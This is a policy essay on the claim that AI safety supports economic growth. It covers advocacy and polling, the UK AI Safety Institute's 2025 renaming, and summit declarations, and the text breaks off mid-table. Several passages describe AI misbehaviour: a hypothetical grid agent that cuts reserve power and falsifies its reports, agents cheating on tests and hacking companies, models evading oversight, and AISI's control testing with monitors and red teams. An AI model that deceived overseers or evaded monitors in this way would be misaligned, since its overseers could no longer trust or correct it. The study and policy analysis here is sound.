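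AE Studio does the kind of research it wants the government to fund, and its staff admitted in the earlier post that this had made them reluctant to lobby for it at first. Their request still makes economic sense, since companies tend to neglect research that their rivals can use for free. But "capability-friendly" excludes safeguards that make a model slower or more expensive, and companies are least likely to fund those on their own. AE Studio accepted that limit because, according to the earlier post, its staff thought it safe to bet that a Republican government would not tolerate any significant alignment tax.

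In May 2026, more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, urged him to have the government test and approve the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). The prevailing view in the White House was that America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light, and even officials who favoured testing had backed away from requiring approval.

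The letter came from the Humans First campaign. People from effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on catastrophic risk, had a role in the campaign's origins. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that this made some Trump allies wonder whether the campaign was "astroturf", a fake grassroots movement with rich backers. AE Studio had warned advocates about this problem, saying the case needed real conservatives rather than people pretending to be conservative.

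### Companies and their trade bodies

Anthropic tells customers that it is the careful AI company. Gioino (2026) reports in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that Amodei told Fortune this reputation reassured corporate buyers that Anthropic's models were less risky than its competitors'. He may well be right, but buyers may also have chosen the models because they wrote software well, and Amodei has an obvious interest in crediting safety. Even if he is right, Anthropic may only have won customers from its rivals, as Volvo did.

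Amodei's later request for a law to block dangerous models is compatible with this claim, since a law could require the safety that customers won't pay for. It is hard to tell whether such a law would serve Anthropic's commercial interests. Smaller rivals might struggle with the cost, but if every company had to be careful, Anthropic would lose a selling point.

techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, used the growth argument when AISI published its research agenda in May 2025. techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) told the companies that dealing with security risks was "essential for building public confidence and enabling widespread adoption". It praised AISI's work but did not ask for more or fewer rules. techUK's members lose nothing by this praise, because AISI's tests are voluntary, and some could gain from it by selling assurance.

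*Making AI trustworthy does not constrain growth*, an opinion article in the Singapore newspaper The Business Times, makes a narrower claim for an audience of executives. Its writer, who talks to large firms across Asia, accepts that slowing frontier development could give companies time to improve safety, but argues that none of that "makes a chief executive more willing to connect an agent to payroll". Executives want to know what they are accepting when they give a model access to their data, and to control what it does with that access. So the writer asks model providers for transparency and controls, which they could supply without doing any research on catastrophic risk.

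### Why the same argument leads to opposite policies

Rosenblatt wants the government to reward alignment without penalising anyone who neglects it. A Labour parliamentarian makes a similar claim about growth but wants an AI bill that would make pursuing superintelligence illegal, with AISI as the likely regulator. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, the parliamentarian tells party members that Britain "cannot safely leverage AI for growth without regulation on the most advanced systems". The article also quotes a ControlAI statement, supported by more than 100 members of Parliament from several parties, that binding regulation would let the UK "secure the benefits and mitigate the risks of AI".

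The two writers disagree about whether companies will do enough safety work unless they are forced to, a question the growth argument leaves open. The more someone believes that the market rewards safety, the less reason they have to support regulation. An advocate who wants binding rules therefore has to tell ministers both that safety is good for business and that businesses will not provide enough of it.

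National security can also be an argument for or against AI safety measures. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American officials and AI firms use the race with China as a reason to avoid regulation. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". AE Studio uses the same race as a reason to pay for alignment, and lists a Wall Street Journal article called *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe* among its press pieces.

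### How listeners respond

A researcher could test whether the growth argument persuades people by giving similar groups different messages, about growth, national security or catastrophe, and comparing their support for the same policy. Nobody seems to have published that experiment, although several studies have run parts of it.

Only one of these studies, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), tested politicians. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six versions. Some told a story, such as a man's wrongful arrest after a facial-recognition error, some gave expert information, and one just described the think tank. They then recorded who clicked a link, or signed up for or attended a webinar.

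Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the plain description, which would be a rise from 10 legislators in 100 to 13, for example. Among legislators of both parties, emails about economic and geopolitical competition did no better than emails about ethical and social harm. This is some evidence against the common belief that politicians listen only to economic arguments. But clicks are weak evidence of how legislators will vote, they responded a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the economic emails did not claim that safety causes growth.

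The public finds warnings about human extinction less compelling than warnings about everyday life. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Messages about jobs did best and messages about children also did well, while messages about existential risk came last. Messages about weapons did moderately well, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest people.

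This method ranks messages against one another, so one has to come last even if people find them all convincing. Three messages are also very few for a theme, and one badly received message lowered the whole score for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public for regulation, so they asked what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They did not include a message about growth, perhaps because few people would sign a petition for faster adoption.

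Their solution is to campaign on jobs and children and use the resulting pressure to get rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. It is a second indirect route to the same policies, and it fits badly with the first. If an advocate tells ministers that safety will speed up the adoption of AI, but tells voters that AI threatens their jobs, the voters have a reason to oppose that adoption.

People may also think a catastrophe is likely without making it a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a mid-2026 survey of 3,008 registered American voters, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

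A real incident seems to make warnings about AI more believable. The research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans in July and August 2026. Participants heard a script arguing for AI rules and turned a dial to show their moment-to-moment reactions. In the first round, the script justified concern about catastrophe by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and future dangers no longer seemed implausible to them.

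Engagious doesn't report scores or participant numbers. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by admitting that the risk sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not account for all of the improvement. But an earlier experiment also suggests that forecasts don't alarm people much, even when they concern jobs. In March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, researchers gave people different dates for the arrival of AI that could take their jobs. Those who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was decades away.

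Engagious also tested a script for the other side, and participants disbelieved many of its promises about health, food and the economy. Voters who doubt that AI will bring extraordinary growth won't be much impressed by the argument that safety makes it possible. Participants supported the proposed rules, such as compulsory incident reports and an emergency off switch, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The conservatives liked these specific measures more than the general idea of regulation.

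### Do voters need the growth argument?

Voters in several countries prefer safety to innovation when they have to choose. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the United States in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked which was better. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether the government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

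Because the features varied independently, Lundgren and Tallberg could measure the effect of each one. A proposal aimed at safety was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one aimed at innovation, or roughly 56% against 44%. This gap was about four times as large as the gap for either of the other features. It was widest in the UK, Germany and the United States, and was not statistically significant in China. Respondents' position on the left or right made no difference.

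The preference for safety was weaker among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job. Most ministers and senior officials belong to that group. If they share its preferences, the growth argument may be more useful in a ministry than in an election campaign. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not survey officials, and they designed their study around a trade-off between safety and innovation, which people who make the growth argument reject.

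American polls that mention a downside of regulation give similar results. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that voters consistently chose rules, even when told that America might lose its lead. But people also find arguments against rules convincing. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation showed 1,202 adults several arguments against compulsory tests for AI that makes important decisions about people's lives. Majorities of 59% to 69% found them convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation. Advocates who argue that safety helps growth are at least answering an objection that most people take seriously.

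The size of the majority that supports federal oversight of AI depends on how the question is worded. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters. The poll asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was lowest for testing models for national-security risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, but the questions differed in more than their subject, so this doesn't show that security is a weak argument.

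The same poll supports the growth argument a little. Support for banning a data centre fell by 19 points when the pollsters offered the alternative of allowing it with mandatory safeguards. The AI Policy Institute concludes that voters object to unregulated data centres. Rules might therefore help companies win permission to build. However, offering a compromise usually draws some people away from a ban, and voters may have been thinking of safeguards for water and electricity rather than AI safety.

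### When people defend a cause by its usefulness

Advocates might win an audience with the growth argument and still damage their cause. The closest research is about diversity at work. In an interview with Time, the management researcher Oriane Georgeac calls a reason for diversity "instrumental" if it is based on the benefit to the bottom line. A non-instrumental reason is that diversity matters in itself. By this definition, the growth argument is an instrumental reason for safety.

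Georgeac and Rattan (2022), in *The Business Case for Diversity Backfires*, classified companies' statements about diversity and found the business case far more common than the fairness case. They then tested how such statements affected the people they were meant to attract. In one experiment with 480 African-American students, described in Smith School of Business' *The problem with how we talk about diversity*, those who read a business case expected more rejection and less of a sense of belonging. In *The hidden dangers of the business case for diversity*, Georgeac and Rattan advise that it is best to give no justification for diversity.

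Most of this doesn't carry over to AI. Georgeac told Carrier Management (2022) that the business case for diversity does harm by tying particular identities to particular contributions at work, so that people expect the company to judge them as members of a group. Nobody reading a government's plan for AI safety is in that position. A person might dislike hearing that the state protects them because they are good for the economy, but that is a different feeling, which the experiments didn't measure.

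Glyphy's *Why the ‘business case’ for diversity isn’t working* says that when a company's results get worse, people who believe in the business case are more willing to drop its diversity programmes. Glyphy is a weak source, an unsigned web page, but the logic applies directly to AI. A minister who funds research on loss of control to increase adoption has a reason to cut it if adoption booms without it or if the research doesn't increase trust, while a minister who funds it because people might die does not.

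Researchers could test whether the growth argument secures lasting funding by giving real officials one of two memos. Half would read a memo defending safety research by its effect on growth, and half would read one about preventing deaths. Both groups would then learn that adoption had doubled without the research, and would decide whether to keep paying for it. If the first group cut more, that would suggest that funding won with the growth argument is easier to lose when adoption doesn't depend on the research.

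### Does talk of safety frighten customers?

Gioino argues that companies should stop advertising safety because the word reminds people of danger. She uses airlines as her example. According to research she cites by the historian Richard Popp, by the 1930s airlines avoided advertisements that showed mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, since any of these might make a passenger think of a crash. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s, when it ran a campaign about its security while hijackers and bombers threatened transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people.

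Gioino thinks Amodei makes the same mistake, because each time he calls Anthropic the safe company he implies that AI is unsafe. She cites a Gallup survey in which trust in businesses' use of AI had fallen after two years of gains. But Amodei has written that people think badly of AI because the industry hasn't yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases, and not because chief executives talk about risk. The survey can't show which explanation is right, since many other things happened in the same period.

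The airlines' history supports a weaker conclusion than Gioino draws from it. Leaders of the aircraft industry had campaigned for federal safety rules in the 1920s, so by the 1930s inspectors were enforcing safety while airlines left it out of their advertisements. An AI company could likewise improve its safety work without advertising it. It would still have to tell some customers about that work, because a hospital buying a diagnostic tool wants test results, unlike a holidaymaker choosing a flight. Pan Am's experience is a better warning to Anthropic, because a company that sells itself on safety has more to lose from an accident. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests.

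Staying silent also fails companies once an accident is public. Most people in the focus groups had not heard about the Hugging Face accident, so silence might have worked on them for a few weeks. Then they heard the story as part of an argument for regulation, with no company there to explain what it had changed since. The focus groups also partly support Amodei. His warnings, and those of Musk and Altman, had little effect on conservatives, who were far more worried by what the agents had done. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, so Gioino may be right about part of the public.

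### Advocates who want a halt

Some people who worry about catastrophic risk think adoption is the wrong thing to promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. They want an international agreement to stop its development. If they are right, a more trusted AI industry is more dangerous, and a certificate that reassured the energy supplier about its agent would add slightly to the risk, because revenue from satisfied customers pays for the next, more capable model.

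Supporters of a halt to the most advanced AI also object to defending safety by its economic benefits. That defense invites a comparison of benefits and costs, and a halt would cost investors an enormous amount. They would rather say that no profit could justify the risk. Whether that is reasonable depends mostly on how likely the disaster is. The researchers in Singapore ask for money because they think research can make advanced AI safer, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it can do so in time.

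Other politicians ask for a slowdown without promising growth in return. In Senator Gounardes' *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI point to agents that cheated on tests and hacked real companies. They call these incidents a "warning shot" and ask for a slowdown to protect the public.

The Labour parliamentarian who wants superintelligence banned also hopes to keep the growth from AI by letting specialised tools thrive while the law stops companies from building general systems that can outthink people. This works only if a regulator can tell the two apart. Businesses now rent general-purpose models for tasks such as customer service and programming, and developers make those models more useful by making them more generally capable. A ban that applied only to systems far more capable than today's would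 sacrifice little growth at first. One strict enough to stop the next few generations would take away products that customers want, and its supporters would then have to justify it by the deaths it might prevent.

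## The UK institute's move from safety to security, 2023 to 2025

When the UK government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, it asked the institute to study risks ranging from biased software to the loss of human control over AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. Ministers promised economic benefits on both occasions. As they talked more about growth, they dropped some risks from their speeches and policy papers and kept others.

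### The founding remit

A week before the first AI safety summit, Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, announced that Britain would set up the world's first AI safety institute (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). Speaking at the Royal Society in London, he said that a speech about AI's opportunities would have been easier to give, but that the responsible thing was to talk about the dangers. The institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation", to the most extreme, which was that humanity might lose control of AI completely. Sunak thought this very unlikely and said nobody needed to lose sleep over it, but he argued that leaders had to act when many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning.

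Sunak also offered an economic reason. The institute would make its work available to the world, which he called morally right and also economically right for families and businesses, "because the future of AI is safe AI". He argued that a country that led the world in safe AI would attract more of the industry's jobs and investment. This differs somewhat from the usual growth argument, which depends on whether the public trusts AI products rather than on where AI companies choose to invest.

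The UK government's press release of 2 November, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, repeated the range of risks from bias to loss of control. Its policy paper for Parliament, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the details. The institute's mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and its first evaluations would probably cover four areas. Staff would test whether models could help people acquire weapons, commit cybercrime or spread disinformation. They would study effects on society, including discrimination, invasions of privacy and manipulation. They would also look for weaknesses in the safeguards on models, and for abilities that might lead to a loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or self-replicating.

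The government added that the institute would "pave the way for increased adoption" by making advanced AI safer. So the growth argument was part of AISI's official purpose from its first month, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute and its remit still covered discrimination.

In the same paper, however, the government ruled out the most direct way of reassuring buyers by saying that AISI would not declare any AI system safe. AISI would also take no responsibility for decisions to release a system. It could therefore affect adoption only indirectly, through better models or general confidence that somebody competent was checking them.

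### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

After Labour won the election of July 2024, the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, asked Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who had helped prepare the 2023 safety summit, to write a plan for getting more out of AI. His plan, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), came out on 13 January with 50 recommendations, most of them about computing power, data, skills and adoption. It includes an estimate that adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030.

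*Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, noted a shift in tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth". The technology news site eWeek exaggerated when it reported that the plan scarcely mentioned safety. Clifford listed Britain's leadership on AI safety among the "crucial prerequisites" for benefiting from AI and devoted a section to regulation, safety and assurance.

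Two recommendations in that section directly concern safety work. Clifford recommended continuing to support and expand AISI, citing the influence it gave Britain abroad and the need to stay attractive to leading researchers. He also recommended supporting the assurance industry, partly by building tools that check whether AI systems "perform as claimed". He gave the reason that it would "increase trust and adoption" only for assurance. This fits the evidence on what buyers worry about, since a firm that doubts a product's accuracy would learn more from such a check than from research on whether a frontier model could escape its developers.

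Clifford's evidence that safety can drive growth is thin. He cited Britain's cyber security industry and its regulatory sandboxes, in which start-ups test new financial products under a regulator's supervision. But firms buy cyber security mainly to protect themselves, and a sandbox helps start-ups by making the rules easier to handle, so we can learn little from either example about safeguards that protect other people.

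The plan also has a recommendation that could conflict with the argument that safety supports growth. If regulators remained too cautious, Clifford wrote, the government should consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance", which could override industry regulators to license trials of AI products. He suggested starting with small pilots. Here he treated caution as an obstacle to growth, as opponents of safety rules usually do.

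The UK government published its response the same day. It accepted both recommendations on safety work. It also promised to consult on a law to protect people from the "critical risks" of the next generation of the most powerful models, and said it intended to make AISI a statutory body. Clifford had not asked for either in those terms, and Kyle mentioned neither when he renamed the institute a month later.

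### The renaming

Kyle announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. The UK government's accompanying press release was titled *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*; the Plan for Change was Labour's programme for government. The release said that a "revitalised" AISI would boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake, and that economic growth would follow. Clifford had earlier made the same claim about assurance.

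In the press release, officials named the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. All of these involve a person who means to do harm. AISI would have a new team working on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Officials did not mention loss of control over AI.

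In the speech itself, Kyle put the risk of losing control of AI back in. He began by rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and said that "businesses will only use these technologies if they can trust them". This is wrong as a general rule, since small firms that worry about AI are increasingly using it. But when Kyle described the work of AISI's scientists, he listed weapons and cyberattacks and then said that they wanted to understand how AI could "undermine human control". Later he warned that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs".

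This was stronger language than Sunak's. It also went well beyond the growth argument, because someone who wants to avoid a disaster at all costs does not weigh it against the benefits of adoption. Yet Kyle then immediately promised that AISI's testing was "not a barrier to market access". The two statements are hard to reconcile, because somebody would have to keep a model off the market if AISI found it likely to escape human control, and Kyle did not say who would do so.

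Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". In a letter of the same date to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the change matched what the public would expect of such an institute. Both documents repeat the warning that risks may come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, but omit his remarks about human control and catastrophe. The omission may mean little, since a short letter has less room than a speech, but members of Parliament who read only these documents got a milder account than the audience in Munich.

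He also told Parliament that his department would handle work on bias through its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and through its work on assurance.

On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how the company's assistant, Claude, could improve public services and how AI could speed up scientific research. The government hoped to sign similar agreements with other leading companies. Anthropic also said it would continue to work with AISI on evaluations. The agreement gave ministers an interest in Anthropic's success, and so a reason to hope that the stronger institute they announced that day would find nothing wrong with Claude. Nothing suggests that anyone softened a test as a result.

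### Harm with no attacker

The exact difference between safety and security varies between government documents. In the institute's founding paper of 2023, the UK government defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, which could be "deliberate or accidental". It defined AI security as protecting AI systems from malicious people who might disrupt, damage or steal them, or leak information about them.

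By those definitions, a terrorist who used a model to design a virus would be a safety problem, because he would be using the model rather than attacking it. In 2025 Kyle called the same danger a security risk, by which he meant a risk to national security, the protection of the country and its people.

The harder case is an accident. Suppose the company that runs an electricity grid uses an AI agent to balance supply and demand, and the agent's developer rewarded it in training for keeping costs down. One winter evening, without being hacked or told to do harm, the agent shuts down the reserve power stations to save money and alters its reports so that its supervisors won't notice. The grid fails, and patients who depend on machines at home die.

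This is a safety failure under the 2023 definition but not a security failure, because there was no attacker. An official who had only the February 2025 press release would struggle to classify it, since every example there involves someone who intends harm. The Munich speech does cover it, because Kyle spoke of risks from the models themselves and mentioned the critical infrastructure that keeps the country secure.

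A less dramatic accident would be if the energy supplier's customer-service agent learned from old records to offer worse tariffs to people from some ethnic minorities. Again, there would be no attacker. AISI's remit covered this kind of discrimination in 2023 but has not since 2025.

| What happens | AI safety, as defined in 2023 | AI security, as defined in 2023 | AISI's focus since February 2025 |
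|---|---|---|---|
| A thief steals a model's weights | Yes, if harm follows | Yes | Yes |
| A terrorist uses a model to design a virus | Yes | No | Yes |
| The grid agent causes a blackout by itself | Yes | No | Yes |
| The supplier's agent overcharges minorities | Yes | No | No |

So "security", as the British government now uses the word, covers any harm serious enough to threaten the country, even if there is no attacker. AISI's staff work with that meaning. But most people associate security with enemies, and the wider meaning comes from speeches and research plans rather than from any law. A future minister who took the word in its ordinary sense could cut the work on loss of control and still say that the institute was doing the work its name describes.

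### What the institute did under its new name

AISI published its research agenda three months after the renaming. The opening, which mentions growth, living standards and "safe adoption", reads like a statement from Kyle's press office, but the research listed after it is much closer to the 2023 plan.

| What AISI planned to evaluate in 2023 | What it was researching in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Help for people who want to do harm | Cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that can serve good or harmful ends) and criminal misuse |
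| Effects on society | Human influence and societal resilience, but bias is not on the list |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | Safeguards, with a team of specialists |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems, with further teams on control and alignment |

The AI Security Institute still studies some of AI's effects on society. Under "human influence", it studies whether AI can manipulate, persuade or deceive people, which was part of the societal research planned in 2023. Under "societal resilience", it studies what happens as frontier systems spread through the economy. The institute chose which risks to study based on whether they could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI made them worse, and whether a government body was best placed to deal with them.

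The programme on autonomous systems deals directly with accidents like the one on the electricity grid. Its staff use fault tree analysis, a method from nuclear power and aviation in which engineers start with a disaster and work backwards through every combination of failures that could cause it. They break the ability to escape control into smaller skills and test models on each. They also want to know whether a model would try to escape, not only whether it could. One of the tests they planned would check whether an AI system could plant weaknesses in its own developer's code without human monitors noticing.

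The AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* counts the possibility that developers lose control of highly intelligent systems among "security risks". It divides the defences into *control* and *alignment*. Control means measures that should hold even if a model is working against its developers, such as having a second AI monitor its actions and pass suspicious ones to a human. To test such measures, one team plays the hostile model and tries to get past them. The institute's researchers think control will stop working reliably once models are too capable for people to check. Alignment would then be necessary, because a model without harmful goals needs less guarding.

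The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* keeps the earlier concern with loss of control but describes it in terms of security. The two problems it sets out are how to stop AI systems from doing things that endanger "our collective security", even when they try to, and how to build systems that don't try. The Alignment Project, which the government launched in July 2025 with over £15 million, pays outside researchers to work on both.

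Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits, according to the UK government. The initial £15 million, about $20 million at the time, was large for the field. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of such research, had paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.

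By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic and Microsoft also supported it. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 each. A shared fund suits research that each company would otherwise prefer its rivals to do.

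The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a lack of trust was one of the biggest barriers to adoption and that alignment research "tackles this head-on". The surveys of firms don't support him, since firms with doubts about AI mostly worry about accuracy, data and liability. Some alignment research may make products more accurate, but a proof that some future model can't deceive its overseers will do little to reassure a shop owner whose chatbot gives customers the wrong opening hours.

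AISI's own researchers gave a more careful reason for the same grants in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. They wrote that society needs confidence that powerful systems will do what people intend, and that methods that work on today's models may fail on later ones. Neither this reason nor the one Geoffrey Irving gave when the fund was launched depends on adoption.

The government had said that a second round of grants would open in the summer of 2026. By August, the AI Security Institute (AISI) said in its notice on *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. Funding then stood at just over £27 million for more than 60 projects. AISI gave no reason in the notice, so it is unclear whether money, staff or priorities had changed.

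### The critics and the reply

Critics of the renaming said that the government was abandoning people harmed by biased AI and that it was copying Washington.

In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London organisation that researches AI's effects on society. Birtwistle said that bias, discrimination and invasions of privacy were well-established harms, that the government had promised to tackle them through AISI, and that it was unclear whether any plan to do so remained. Kyle answered part of this when he told Parliament about his department's other programmes, including one that supports new ways to reduce bias. But that programme is not a substitute for a team with early access to frontier models, and Kyle did not say who would test those models for discrimination in AISI's place.

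Meyer also wrote that AISI no longer seemed to be focusing on AI "running amok". The Munich speech, the research agenda and the Alignment Project all show that he was mistaken. His mistake is understandable, because he first published the article before Kyle spoke, and anyone relying on the press release would have concluded the same. The government's choice of words did some damage, because it gave the public the impression that work on loss of control had stopped when the government had kept it going.

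Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". This is untrue if "security" means what the government meant by it in 2023, because protecting AI systems from attack was only part of one of the four areas. Hogarth has a better case if the word means serious danger to the public, since three of the four areas fit that description. In 2023, moreover, Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported experts' objections that ministers paid too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to the harm AI was already doing.

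Kyle's claim that AISI had "always" focused on these priorities is harder to defend. The government had put discrimination in the founding remit, and Meyer points out that AISI had invited grant applications on subjects such as bias in AI used by transport and emergency services. Kyle also said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". That is hard to reconcile with his announcement that it would leave bias alone, unless it had already been doing very little on bias.

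The growth argument does not explain why the government dropped bias as a concern but kept loss of control. When the European Commission first argued that trust would speed up the uptake of AI, biased software was one of its main examples. A bank that wants to use AI for loan decisions has good reason to worry about discrimination, which is illegal, but little reason to worry about an AI system escaping from its developer. A ministry that cared only about adoption would therefore have kept bias and dropped loss of control. If Kyle meant assurance to win buyers' trust and AISI to guard against disasters, most of the growth he promised from AISI would have to come from somebody else's work.

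American politics better explains the choice about bias. Meyer saw the new mission as part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Donald Trump, who had returned to office in January and was hostile to diversity programmes. That same week, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, though the government denied following the American lead, according to eWeek. The reference to freedom of speech also fits Meyer's view. AISI's founding paper did not include freedom of speech in the institute's work, but it did cover disinformation, and many American conservatives regarded efforts against disinformation as censorship.

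Other facts don't fit so well with the explanation that the government wanted to please Washington. Kyle commissioned the Action Plan months before Trump's election, and the government published it a week before Trump's inauguration, so the turn towards growth came first. That aim also gave Kyle no reason to say that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. He said it three days after the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety.

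## The argument at international summits and in other governments

The Paris summit where Vance spoke was the third in a series. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea the second in May 2024, and India the fourth in February 2026. At each summit, governments endorsed at least one joint text. These texts are not legally binding, but they are the best record of what governments were willing to promise together about catastrophic risk, and of how that changed as they talked more about growth.

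### What governments signed

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. They were worried about cyberattacks, biotechnology and loss of control. They also welcomed efforts to build public trust so that AI could reach its full potential, and favoured regulation that was "pro-innovation and proportionate". They promised to identify shared risks, base their policies on them and support a network of safety research, but they set no deadlines and let each country choose its own approach.

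A smaller group, which did not include China, discussed testing on the second day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the EU agreed with leading AI companies that governments and developers needed to work together. The United States used the summit to announce its own institute to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023).

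In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders of the same ten countries and the EU gave innovation the same weight as safety, calling safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of the language of AI executives, treats this as an early sign that governments were losing interest in safety.

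The ministers' actions the next day don't fit that reading. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), 27 countries and the EU made the most specific promises about catastrophic risk of any summit. They described models that could help terrorists and other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. In the same document, they said they intended to support the adoption of AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance. China attended the session but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

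Sixteen AI companies made commitments of their own in Seoul. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI among them. The companies promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a frontier model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. No government promised to halt development or deployment. But *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American think tank IAPS, notes that by early 2026 several of the companies still hadn't published the safety frameworks they had promised.

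Nine months after Seoul, governments stated the growth argument more strongly but promised much less. The Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) said that benefiting from AI "depends on advancing Trust and Safety", which makes safety a strict precondition for growth. Yet it did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. Transformer's *Leaked* compared the statement with its predecessors and found neither the thresholds promised in Seoul nor a plan to produce them later. The new projects concerned AI in the public interest, energy use and jobs. The only specific risk the signatories promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity".

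*Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents the Paris text as building on those from Bletchley and Seoul. The signatories praised both summits and noted the companies' commitments, but did not continue the work on thresholds.

At the New Delhi summit, governments focused mainly on adoption. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) calls secure and trustworthy AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". The governments recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", but did not say what dangers security was meant to prevent. They also took note of voluntary guidelines and platforms for sharing tools, computing resources and examples of successful uses.

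| Summit | Catastrophic risk | Growth | Signatories | Main promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Named, including loss of control | Public trust helps AI reach its potential | 28 countries and the EU | Study shared risks and base policies on them |
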